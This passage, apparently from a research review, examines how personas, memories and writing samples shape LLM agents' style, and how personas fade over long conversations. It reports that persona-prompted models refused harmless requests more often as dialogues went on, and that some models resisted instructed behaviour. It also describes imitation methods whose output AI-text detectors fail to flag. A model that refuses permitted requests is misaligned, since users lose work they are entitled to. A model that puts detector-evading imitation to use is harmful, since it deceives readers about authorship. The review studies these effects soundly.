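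The control agent used the default files and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents had a different personality file, four had a different model, and four had different operating rules. Contradictions in the table are words and phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but", so the measure is crude.

| Agent | What differed from the control | Words per message | Questions per 100 sentences | Contradictions per 100 sentences |
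|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Oracle | Personality | 9 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Mirror | Personality | 84 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Contrarian | Personality | 122 | 23.4 | 32.7 |
| Explainer | Personality | 261 | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 96 | 0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144 | 2.6 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 191 | 1.6 | 20.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 216 | 2.1 | 16.3 |
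| Drifter | Rules | 66 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Sentinel | Rules | 85 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Maverick | Rules | 89 | 18.6 | 6.3 |
| Ghost | Rules | 93 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

Average length varied 28-fold, from 9 to 261 words, and Wilson and colleagues attribute this range almost entirely to the personality file. That is true of the full range, but largely because of Oracle, which averaged 9 words. Without Oracle, the personality agents averaged 84 to 261 words, while changing only the model gave averages of 92 to 216. Opus with the default personality wrote nearly as much as the Explainer.

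Oracle's extreme brevity is also a weak test of personality. Its file includes the line "one precise sentence beats a paragraph" and prohibits questions, so the agent was following direct instructions about form. GPT 5.4 also asked no questions, although its file had no such rule. A persona can therefore produce behaviour in one model that another model shows by default.

An instruction to be brief didn't always work. The operating rules for Ghost and Sentinel included a preference for "short, measured responses", but Ghost wrote slightly longer messages than the control, and the two averaged more words than Maverick and Drifter, which had no such rule. This would fit Kim and colleagues' view that a model follows an identity better than an instruction about behaviour. Each session's opening prompt also told the personality agents to act according to their personality file, which may have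 strengthened the file's influence.

The main weakness is that each condition had only one agent. Each agent ran for about 400 sessions, but its messages are not independent, because most of the agents could remember earlier sessions and repeat a habit picked up by chance. Maverick's many questions, for example, could be due to its combination of freedom and memory, or to an early conversation. A second Maverick would help to settle this. Oracle's 9 words are so far from the control's 92 that chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the smaller differences in the table deserve little confidence.

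The experiment also never combined a new personality with a new model. All four personality agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the experiment doesn't show whether Oracle would be as terse on Opus, or whether the Explainer would write even more there.

### Outlines, phrases and function words

Encyclopedia articles allow a closer comparison than social media posts because the subject can stay fixed while the persona changes. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write articles from memory under three personas: scientific and neutral, left-leaning, and conservative. They compared each model's articles on the same subject across personas, using 30 subjects for each model and topic.

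The personas changed what the articles emphasised. In articles about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning persona used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 words than the conservative one. The three main topics produced 37 significant differences in vocabulary, while two less political topics, quantum physics and the manga series *One Piece*, together produced six. Factual precision, the share of checkable claims that the evidence supported, differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between personas.

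The next table shows how similar the articles were in form. For headings and three-word sequences, the score is the number of items two articles share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Two articles with six headings each, three of them shared, would score 3/9, or 0.33.

| Feature compared across personas | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Section headings | 0.02–0.06 | 0.77–0.98 |
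| Three-word sequences | 0.04–0.11 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Function words (cosine similarity) | 0.96–0.98 | 0.97–0.98 |

GPT-5-mini wrote almost entirely new headings for each persona, while Llama mostly kept the same ones. The score may overstate this difference. It counts "Early life" and "Early life and education" as different headings, which exaggerates the changes in GPT-5-mini's outlines. Llama's articles also averaged only 2.1 sections in the project's main collection, compared with 6.0 for GPT-5-mini, and short lists of headings match more easily. Saeed and Razniewski did not compare repeated articles by the same persona, but they set the temperature to 0, which should have kept random variation small.

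Phrasing changed in both models, although low overlap is normal for this measure. On a similar measure, the project's articles shared only 2.6% of their three-word sequences with Wikipedia articles on the same subjects. Two personas of one model therefore seem to share more phrases with each other than the model shares with Wikipedia, though differences in article length could explain some of this.

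### How similar are two unrelated authors?

Researchers have used function words such as "the" and "of" to identify authors since 1963, when Mosteller and Wallace used 70 of them to analyse the Federalist Papers (*Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, 2026). People use these words whatever the topic, so their frequencies can reveal a writer's habits.

Saeed and Razniewski counted how often 100 function words appeared in each article and found a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 between personas. They conclude that the persona leaves the model's stylistic fingerprint intact. But they do not report the similarity between two unrelated authors, so it is hard to tell whether these scores are unusually high.

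It would probably be high as well, because all English writers use "the" far more than "she", and the most common words dominate the cosine. The invented figures below show the problem with the rates of six words per 1,000 words of text.

| Word | Author A | Author B | Average of many authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 50 | 56 |
| of | 30 | 22 | 28 |
| and | 30 | 38 | 32 |
| to | 25 | 28 | 26 |
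| a | 20 | 25 | 22 |
| in | 20 | 16 | 18 |

Author B uses "of" about a quarter less often than author A, and uses "and" about a quarter more often. These are large differences in style, but the cosine similarity is 0.98.

A better method subtracts the average first, leaving only each author's departures from ordinary English. The cosine for A and B then falls to −0.93 because they depart from the average in nearly opposite directions. *Statistical patterns of word frequency suggesting the probabilistic nature of human languages* (2020) takes this approach with 2,707 works by 316 authors, representing each work by how far its rates for the 3,000 most common words differ from the standard rates.

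Chance also limits the score. A writer who uses "the" at a constant rate of 60 per 1,000 words would use it about 54 times in a 900-word article, give or take seven. Even two articles by the same person would therefore score somewhat below 1, and 0.96 to 0.98 may be close to the highest score possible at this length. The result is compatible with an unchanged fingerprint, but comparing GPT-5-mini with Llama on the same subjects would show whether the measure can detect a different one.

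The personas also required little change in the models' function words. The left-leaning persona's instructions are about which issues to emphasise, and the task is always to write an encyclopedia article. A persona with instructions to write in a different style would be a fairer test of whether the fingerprint can change.

### Personas that ask for worse writing

In *MatrAIx*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested such personas as part of a system for trying out products on simulated users. They chose ten habits, including politeness, humour, storytelling, wordiness and the use of comments in computer code. For each habit, five personas had it and five had its opposite. All performed tasks in four settings: a survey, a chatbot conversation, a website and an app. Another model judged whether the assigned habit appeared in what the agent wrote or did.

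Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 showed the assigned habit in 366 of 400 trials, and agents running on GPT-5.6-sol did so in 317. Both models did best on coding habits, which Claude showed in 100% of trials and GPT in 91%. For the other habits, such as humour and politeness, the rates were 88% and 73%.

On GPT-5.6-sol, none of the five long-winded personas came across as long-winded in any of the four settings. Li and colleagues invited the model to elaborate, then tried personas whose other traits also suggested wordiness, but neither helped much. Both models sometimes failed to be rude, to use careless or colloquial language, or to avoid concrete examples. Li and colleagues describe the agents as declining to degrade their own output, and suggest that training has made some habits too strong for a persona to change.

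The evidence is good for GPT-5.6-sol's concise style, which persisted across settings and prompts, and weaker for politeness. On Opus, none of the five impolite personas was rude in the app setting, though at least four were rude in the survey and website settings. Li and colleagues treat the app result as a limit set by the model's training. But Opus can evidently play a rude person, so the app tasks may have given little occasion for rudeness. Half of Opus's failures were in the app setting.

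The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, which may have recognised habits more easily in its own writing than in GPT-5.6-sol's, and this could explain part of the gap between the two models. The chatbot setting also used different software for GPT-5.6-sol.

The Explainer on Moltbook shows that a persona can make a model write at length. But that persona called for complete explanations, while GPT-5.6-sol's long-winded personas were supposed to ramble. Perhaps a persona makes a model write more only when the extra text is useful.

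### The same customers on different models

Li and colleagues also gave about 1,000 personas to each of three models and had them choose a subscription to Notion, a note-taking program. The share that picked a paid plan was 23.2% with Opus 4.8, 75.8% with GPT 5.5 and 93.9% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The size of the persona's company had no significant effect with any of the models. If a firm used these simulated customers to set its prices, the results would depend mostly on which model it chose.

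In another test, personas talked to a financial chatbot and decided whether to keep using it. The share that would stop varied widely by model, from 14.5% with Opus and 18.5% with GPT 5.5 to 71.9% with Haiku. But the personas' assigned level of trust had a significant effect with all three models, and the four trust groups ranked in the same order by likelihood of stopping. This was the only one of the eight tasks in which a persona attribute had a significant effect with every model.

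### Swapping memories

Agents that run for days also accumulate memories, which become part of the prompt alongside the persona. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much each contributes. The study ran a social world of 50 Qwen3.5-122B agents that had no assigned goals. Each agent had a fixed persona and chose what to write in its memory.

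In one run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They saved copies of the agents at intervals and gave the copies personality tests outside the simulation. The authoritarian agent's results were far from the other agents' results. The researchers then combined an ordinary persona with the authoritarian agent's memory, and the authoritarian persona with an ordinary agent's memory.

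The first hybrid scored 0.66 and the second 0.64 on a scale where 0 is the centre of the ordinary population and 1 is the most extreme authoritarian result. The researchers repeated the swap with twenty pairs of agents. An agent given either the other agent's persona or its memory moved about 60% of the way towards the other agent's results. Memory had the larger effect, by about a tenth (p = 0.02).

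If persona and memory had separate effects that added up, the two percentages would sum to 100%. They sum to about 120%, so the effects probably overlap. The authoritarian agent wrote its memories in character, so an ordinary agent that receives them is in effect reading a second persona prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show that experience matters more than character.

The swap also affected behaviour inside the simulation. When the researchers exchanged two agents' memories and conversation histories and restarted it, each agent immediately behaved, from its next turn on, like the one whose history it had received. The conversation history may have been enough to cause this, since models tend to continue the patterns in their context, as Kong and colleagues' long conversations suggested.

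All twenty pairs involved the same authoritarian agent, and a less extreme persona might have a weaker effect on the tests or the memories. The personality tests also measure what an agent says about itself, and earlier experiments showed that a persona changes this more easily than it changes the agent's writing. Alisch and colleagues did not test whether an agent given another agent's memory also adopts that agent's prose style. Their result matters for long-running agents because the persona in the prompt stays fixed while the record of what the agent has written grows, and that record may gradually pull the agent away from its assigned character.

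## Imitating real writers from samples of their work

Roytburg and Ippolito's prompts included samples of each persona's old posts, but their classifier identified the personas mostly by topic. Researchers can run a stricter test with real writers by holding back some of a person's work and checking whether the imitation resembles it. Samples might work better than a description, since few people could list the habits that make their own writing recognisable.

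For *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) collected texts by 400 ordinary authors: 50 Reuters journalists, 150 employees of the energy company Enron, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. They split each author's texts into two halves. GPT-4.1 summarised every text in the second half, and other models wrote a new text from each summary. In one condition, the prompt included five random samples from the author's first half and an instruction to imitate their style. In the other, the prompt contained only the summary, the genre and a word count. Because this second prompt did not describe the author's style, the experiment compares showing a style with giving no information about it.

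### Authorship attribution

Authorship attribution means picking a text's author from a list of candidates. Wang and colleagues trained two classifiers for each genre on the first half of the texts. Given a new text, a classifier estimates the probability that each candidate wrote it. There is no "none of these" option, so the classifier always attributes a language model's text to one of the human candidates.

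Top-5 accuracy is the share of texts for which the intended author is among the five most probable candidates. This standard is lenient. If a classifier's top five bloggers have probabilities of 30%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the intended author is fifth, the text counts as a success even though the classifier assigns a 95% probability to someone else having written it. The table shows the results for two of the six models, averaged over the two classifiers.

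| Genre | Guessing | GPT-4o, no samples | GPT-4o, five samples | Gemini-2.0-Flash, no samples | Gemini-2.0-Flash, five samples | Authors' own texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 10% | 83.9% | 86.6% | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Email | 3.3% | 28.6% | 59.7% | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Forum posts | 5% | 18.8% | 27.1% | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Blogs | 5% | 17.2% | 39.4% | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |

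Samples helped in every genre. For email, they closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4o's score without samples and the score of the authors' own texts. They closed 28% of the gap for blogs and only 12% for forum posts.

GPT-4o barely improved on news because it started at 83.9%. Most of this score probably comes from topic, since a model that has seen nothing by a journalist cannot be copying that journalist's style. If one reporter always covers the car industry, any article about carmakers will look like that reporter's work, and the model gets the subject from the summary. News also has a formal register close to a chat model's default voice, so an article's style may do little to contradict the evidence from its topic. But register alone could not produce the score, because all 50 journalists share it.

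Topic may also explain part of the improvement in the other genres. In a follow-up with three models, Wang and colleagues chose samples on the same topic as the target text. Top-5 accuracy fell from 69% to 36% on email and from 44% to 22% on blogs. They suggest that samples on one topic show too little of an author's range. However, a separate measure based on explicit features of style hardly changed (from 72% to 70% on email, and not at all on blogs), so random samples may help partly by supplying names and subjects the author often mentions.

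### Verification, style distance and machine-written text

Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers for authorship verification, which asks whether two texts have the same author. They compared each imitation with the real text that had been summarised. With five samples, GPT-4o passed on 95% of news articles, 96% of emails, 64% of forum posts and 19% of blog posts. Without samples, it still passed on 93% of news articles and 85% of emails. Rates that high without samples are not a sign of successful imitation. The classifiers are probably responding to the content the two texts share.

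The measure of explicit style calculates how far a text's features, such as word categories and sentence patterns, are from a writer's usual values, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. The writers' own texts were closest on average, and imitations generated with samples were significantly closer than texts generated without them. This is better evidence that samples convey some style, because it depends less on a classifier that may have learned topics.

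Most imitations still looked machine-written to the detector GPTZero, which classified at least 99% of the human texts as human. With five samples, it classified 17% of GPT-4o's emails and under 1% of its texts in the other genres as human. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, the figures were 54% for emails and about 20% for the other genres. Wang and colleagues warn that GPTZero may be especially good at recognising GPT models, so the difference between the two models may have little to do with style.

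Passing as human is also different from matching a particular author's style. When the researchers chose samples of about the same length as the target text, the share of forum posts that passed as human rose from 11% to 52%, but the share that matched the intended author's style fell from 72% to 57%. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten barely changed any of the measures.

### Newer models and unfamiliar topics

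In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) removed much of the help that a shared topic gives to imitation. They gave six newer models three Amazon reviews by one person and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles out of 2,144, who should have been easier to imitate.

The researchers measured the distance between texts with LUAR, an embedding model trained to place texts by the same author close together. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. An imitation counted as successful if it was less than 0.265 from the samples, the value that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

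| Model | Average distance from samples | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |

The other three models succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. GPT 5.2's imitations were further from the target author than a stranger's review typically is, so its own habits seem to have outweighed the influence of the samples. A classifier could also tell the six models and the human reviewers apart with 87% accuracy, even though every model had been told to imitate someone else.

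Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, such as "happy with this purchase I would buy this again". Two sets of reviews by the same people had only 58 such matches. Explicitly telling Gemini not to copy reduced its total only to 690.

The other models had the opposite problem. They reused fewer of an author's phrases than the author did, even when the prompt didn't forbid copying. People repeat themselves, and a model that rewords everything loses part of what makes a writer recognisable. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) found the same tendency in GPT-4o, whose imitations of people's emails, text messages and tweets had a more varied vocabulary than the originals. High lexical diversity can therefore be a sign that an imitation has failed.

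### Adding a description

A description might direct the model to the right features if samples alone are too subtle. Gupta and Ishihara tested a weak version of this idea with a longer prompt that mentioned sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, but did not describe how the particular author used them. The longer prompt changed the average distance by less than 0.02 for five of the models and made Grok 4.1 Fast clearly worse.

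Zeng and Nini tried more specific guidance. In one condition, GPT-4o first studied the samples and wrote a checklist of the author's habits, such as favourite words and punctuation. In another, it drafted several plans and texts and voted on the best. Six established methods of authorship verification rejected most of the imitations as not the author's work, and neither approach worked consistently better than a one-sentence instruction with samples.

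Some of these methods may have rejected imitations because they detected machine writing, rather than because the likeness was poor. On email, LUAR's success rate at rejecting GPT-4o's imitations was 69% higher than its success rate at rejecting texts by other people. An imitation could therefore reproduce real habits of its target and still be rejected for traces of the model's default voice.

The best evidence for describing a writer's style in the prompt comes from Kim and Jurgens (2026), *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*. They had models write 1.8 million answers under known style instructions, such as "Use short, punchy words". They then trained a program to infer the instructions from an answer's style embedding, a numerical representation of its style. Given the embedding of a human text, the program writes a description that another model can follow.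 Texts written from these descriptions were 26% closer in style to the human originals than texts produced by methods that put the original in the prompt.

So a description can work better than a sample, at least when a trained program writes the description. The result concerns the style of single texts, which is easier to capture than the habits that run through a person's work. The score also measures the distance between style embeddings, so it may favour a method that starts from a style embedding.

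In Kim and Jurgens's plot of style embeddings, the models' default style lay close to texts written under the instruction "Use professional language only", while the human answers lay near short, punchy texts. This may help explain why models imitate blogs and forum posts so poorly.

### Editing a draft towards one's own style

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested whether people could add the missing style themselves. Their 81 participants each chose six tasks in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows, an apology or a eulogy. They wrote two of the texts unaided. For each of the other four, they supplied notes on the content, which the model o4-mini turned into a draft of about 150 words. They then spent at least two minutes editing the draft to make it sound like them.

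The researchers compared texts by the cosine similarity of their LUAR embeddings. For the tasks where participants rated style as most important, editing raised a draft's similarity to the participant's unaided writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered its similarity to other model-written text from 0.73 to 0.69. Editing also moved drafts more towards the participant's own style than towards other participants' styles, so people were doing more than making the drafts sound generally human. But the edited drafts were still closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own, and edited drafts by different people resembled one another more than their unaided texts did.

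The figures may understate the participants' success, because two unaided texts are a small sample of anyone's style and were written for different tasks from the edited ones. Even vows and an apology written by the same person would have a similarity below 1.

LUAR also responds strongly to small irregularities. One participant added two sentences with a typo ("anotjer") and no spaces after two of the commas, which raised the draft's similarity to their own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. Correcting the errors lowered it to 0.70. This participant never put a space after a comma in their unaided writing, so LUAR had detected a real habit, though perhaps not one they would consider part of their style.

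The participants thought the edited texts represented their style as well as their unaided writing did. They may have overlooked traces of the model, or LUAR may measure features they don't care about. They edited selectively. The edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts, but more than three quarters of the 254 em dashes remained.

The notes could have given the model a sample of each participant's style before any editing began. Baumler and colleagues checked this by comparing drafts made from one person's notes with drafts made from different people's notes. Drafts from the same person's notes were no more alike in style (p = 0.697), which suggests that a user who supplies only notes will get the default voice. The result does not show that the model was unable to imitate its users, because the notes could be as short as 30 characters and the prompt did not mention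 style.

### Would a famous style be easier?

None of these experiments used well-known writers. A model may have learned a famous novelist's style in training, and even memorised passages, so one that fails to imitate bloggers and Amazon reviewers might still imitate Margaret Atwood. Some of the everyday writers' work may also have been in the training data, since the Enron emails are public and researchers have used them for years. But the prompts in *Catch Me If You Can?* did not name the writers, so a model would have had to recognise them from the samples.

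Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared human and machine imitations of 50 acclaimed authors, including Atwood and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes received 20 excerpts by an author, a description of the author's style by literature students and an outline of a passage to write. Readers then saw one human and one machine imitation of each passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style. The 28 writers served as expert readers, though they never judged their own work, and 516 people with college degrees served as general readers.

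The expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that, by majority vote in the same kind of comparison, they chose the human version for style 72% of the time. General readers had no significant preference. With a famous author, 20 samples and an expert description, the models therefore still did not match a skilled human imitator in the expert readers' judgement. That is a higher standard than the other experiments set, though, and a model could fall short of it while imitating Atwood much better than it imitates a blogger. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test unknown authors for comparison, and all three models date from 2024.

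The researchers also trained separate versions of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the writers. Expert readers had a 74% probability of preferring the trained versions' text for style, and general readers 80%. The detector Pangram flagged only 3% of these texts as machine-written, compared with 97% of the prompted ones. GPT-4o could therefore write convincingly in these styles, but not when it was only given samples and a description in the prompt.

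## Return to the default voice in long conversations

The imitation experiments judged one text at a time. A tutor or companion has to keep its persona through a whole conversation, although the instruction usually comes only once, at the start. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) followed personas through more than 100 rounds of dialogue, each consisting of a user's message and a reply.

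### Cutting a dialogue at ten points

The researchers gave seven models, including Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the personas of eight fictional characters, such as the boastful hunter Gaston and the spaceship computer HAL 9000. They ran two kinds of dialogue with each model in character. The persona-directed dialogues were interviews, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" The goal-oriented dialogues used requests that real people had sent to chatbots, for example for a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers also ran both kinds of dialogue without a persona as a baseline.

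Running a new conversation for every test question would have cost too much. Instead, they saved each dialogue and cut it at ten evenly spaced points. In a dialogue of t rounds, the cuts fall after round

i × t / 9, rounded down, for i = 0, 1, …, 9

so a dialogue of 102 rounds has cuts after rounds 0, 11, 22, 34 and so on. The researchers placed each shortened dialogue in front of each test question, as if the user had asked it at that moment. The questions covered personality, the character's life, general tasks and harmful requests. Another language model graded the answers. It also rated the replies in the dialogues themselves for knowledge, style and staying in character.

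In the goal-oriented dialogues, these ratings were significantly lower than at the start by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the final rounds. Even the longest dialogues fitted well within the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once), so the persona prompt remained in the models' input throughout.

The contrast between the two kinds of dialogue may be smaller than it looks, because the ratings compare replies to different messages. An interview gives Gaston more opportunity to boast than a question about Wisconsin's state bird does. When the researchers asked the same questions about the character's life after both kinds of dialogue, the answers got worse after both, with no significant difference between them.

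### Reversion or general decline

The evidence suggests that a model returns to its default voice as its persona fades, rather than becoming erratic. The models' personality scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same models without a persona, especially in the goal-oriented dialogues.

The other result comes from a program that finds sets of words that distinguish two groups of texts. At the start, words such as "Magnificent" distinguished Gemini's answers as Gaston from its baseline answers, which contained phrases such as "As an AI". Over the dialogues, patterns typical of the personas became rarer and those typical of the baseline became more common. By the end, the program found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns. The increase in baseline patterns suggests a return to the default voice rather than merely erratic output.

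The return was only partial, since most of the distinguishing patterns remained. Models with personas refused harmful requests more often as the dialogues went on, which brought them closer to the baseline. But they refused more harmless requests than the baseline at the start, and that number rose further in the interviews.

### Does the persona prompt lose weight?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona prompt. A model divides its attention among all the tokens in its context, and the shares add up to 1. If it spread attention evenly, a persona prompt of P tokens followed by t other tokens would get a share of

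P / (P + t)

A 200-token prompt would get half the attention after 200 tokens of conversation and less than 1% after 25,000.

The idea goes back to *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They had two copies of Llama 2 talk to each other under different instructions and found significant drift within eight rounds. In a smaller version of the model, attention to the instruction dropped from turn to turn but stayed nearly constant within each turn. If the model had simply spread its attention evenly over the growing text, attention to the instruction would have fallen within turns too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that drift and falling attention occur together.

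Better evidence comes from Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, who put the same human-written text after two different prompts and measured how far the model's internal states still differed. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as

t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7

With α at 0.6, about 8% of the difference at 16 tokens of text remains at 1,024. Xiang then increased attention to the prompt enough to cancel the dilution that would occur if attention were spread evenly. In a late layer of the small model Pythia-160m, this lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25. The same boost to a different stretch of text lowered it only to 0.53.

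The boost changed behaviour too. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. Without a boost, 31% of the samples were entirely in French, and with a boost of half the strength, 94% were. This is good evidence that dilution weakens instructions in small models. But the models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and an instruction to answer in French is much simpler than one to play Gaston.

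Dilution also cannot fully explain what happens in the long dialogues. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared dialogues with the same number of tokens, the goal-oriented ones still weakened the persona more, so the content of a conversation matters as well as its length.

### Copying from the conversation

The content of a conversation could matter because models continue patterns in their context, as Kong and colleagues proposed for their three-agent conversations. Every answer in an interview adds text in the character's voice, which the model can copy in later answers. A recipe or an itinerary adds text that sounds more like an assistant.

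One of Xiang's results shows how an instruction can persist through the text it produces. After 512 tokens of free writing, a classifier given only a short stretch of the latest text could no longer detect the prompt's details, phrasing or genre, but it still identified the prompt's language more than 80% of the time, against 50% by chance. The prompt's influence on the model's internal states faded for language too, but a French prompt had led the model to begin in French, and those first sentences made further French more likely.

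Agents also copy their partners. In the experiment with two copies of Llama 2, each agent lost its own instruction and gradually began to follow its partner's. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, reduced this kind of confusion by changing only the labels in the conversation history. They stored who had written each message, then showed each agent the messages marked as its own or its partner's. To test drift, they asked questions about the persona's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and repeated them during it, then compared the answers. Drift was lower in all three models, and human checkers found that agents no longer echoed their partners.

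The new labels barely changed the length of the conversation, so dilution cannot explain the improvement. However, this evidence is about a model copying its conversation partner. None of these studies replaced the model's own assistant-like replies with in-character ones while leaving the user's messages unchanged, which would test whether those replies pull the model back to the default voice.

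### A preference for agreeable replies

Post-training may also make some personas harder to keep, because it rewards replies that people like. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* that this pulls models away from personas that depart from socially expected behaviour, but they did not test this hypothesis.

It is hard to tell from fading personas alone whether training models to be agreeable causes the return to the default voice. The default voice is itself agreeable, so a model that returned to it because the persona prompt had become a smaller share of the conversation would also become more agreeable. Comparing models before and after post-training, or checking whether rude personas fade faster than kind ones, would give better evidence.

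### An agent that stopped being Paul

In February 2026, a personal assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as somebody else. It told its user that it could not reach him on Discord, although they were talking there. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected the "heartbeats", automatic messages that regularly prompted the agent to check for tasks. But he saw no failures in 46 tests when he repeated them with the persona in place.

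The cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which added the persona to the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) only when a session began. When the session resumed, the software restored the conversation but left the persona out of the system prompt. The agent could still read its earlier messages as Paul, but it no longer had the instruction to be him.

Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault on purpose. When the persona was sent only once, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one way, for example by treating Paul as a third party, but none of 20 failed when it was sent on every turn. A single heartbeat was enough to cause the failure, and fifteen did not make it worse. But when the conversation just before the persona was dropped contained many references to it, none of 20 sessions treated Paul as somebody else. The conversation history could therefore maintain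 the persona for at least one more turn, but an automated exchange with little personality in it could cause the model to lose it.

The change was not always visible, because some agents chatted normally again after the user corrected them. When Fraile Navarro then asked them, "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 answered primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona prompt. These figures use categories that he revised after the coders disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17). Paul returned in every session where Fraile Navarro restored the prompt.

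The other agents mostly called themselves Claude. Fraile Navarro interprets this as a return to the model's trained identity. It may also reflect the remaining system prompt, which contained about 27,000 characters of instructions from Claude Code, a program with its own identity. Running the agents in a neutral program would separate these explanations. The study also covers only one model, and others may keep a persona better or worse.

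### Where self-conversations end

Without a human user, a model can drift towards a voice other than the default assistant's. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports debates between pairs of agents on 20 controversial topics, for 20 turns. When both agents ran on the same model, the embeddings of their replies started close to those of other models and then moved towards a region typical of that model. This happened whether the agents had opposing roles or were only told to discuss the topic, and repeated runs ended in similar regions.

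Ko and Geiping support this with a separation score, which is the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour, divided by the model's own spread. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the distance between two groups of texts includes the spread of both, so the score cannot fall below 1. Two models with the same average reply and the same spread would score 2. The eight published scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and four are below 2. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are therefore better evidence than the score.

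When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Other models' responses became more like Claude Haiku's, and they picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. An agent that loses its persona in a mixed group may therefore end up sounding like another agent's model instead of its own.

The debate roles specified an opinion and the reasons for it, but not a manner of speaking. The experiment therefore shows that a model's habits persist under different roles, but it did not test whether a persona with a specified style would persist.

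In the best-known example, reported by Anthropic and recounted by Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. One proposed explanation, still conjecture, is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's warmth. Conversations with a simulated user can also move a model away from its usual assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), conversations about therapy and philosophy did so far more than those about coding and writing.

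### Repeating the persona

If a persona fades because its prompt is far back in the conversation, repeating the prompt should help. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, using four models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played students with moderate or severe ADHD who told a friend about their school day. Every four turns, four models rated the latest messages for 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

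The researchers either repeated the full persona or sent a two-sentence reminder to follow it. They did this on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had changed by more than a set amount. In another condition, another model compared the student's recent symptoms with the earlier ones and wrote new instructions to correct the difference.

| Intervention | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
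|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| New instructions, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All the interventions slowed the decline without stopping it. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder. Waiting for drift before intervening had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and it typically took four or five interventions instead of three.

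The 87% overstates the benefit of new instructions because it leaves out the early decline before any intervention. Over the whole conversation, students with new instructions lost 7.7 points and those with no intervention lost 19.9, so the loss was about 61% smaller with new instructions. The instructions also addressed the same symptoms that the raters scored, which may explain some of the gain.

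A falling score may not always mean that the model is losing the persona. A real student might describe their difficulties early on and then talk about something else. Without human conversations for comparison, it is unclear how steady the score should be.

The effect of the reminders might also have lasted longer in ordinary use, because Leins and colleagues removed each reminder from the context after a single reply. Scores fell by about 5 points on average between ratings when there was no reminder in between, and hardly changed when there was one.

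### A reminder in long coding sessions

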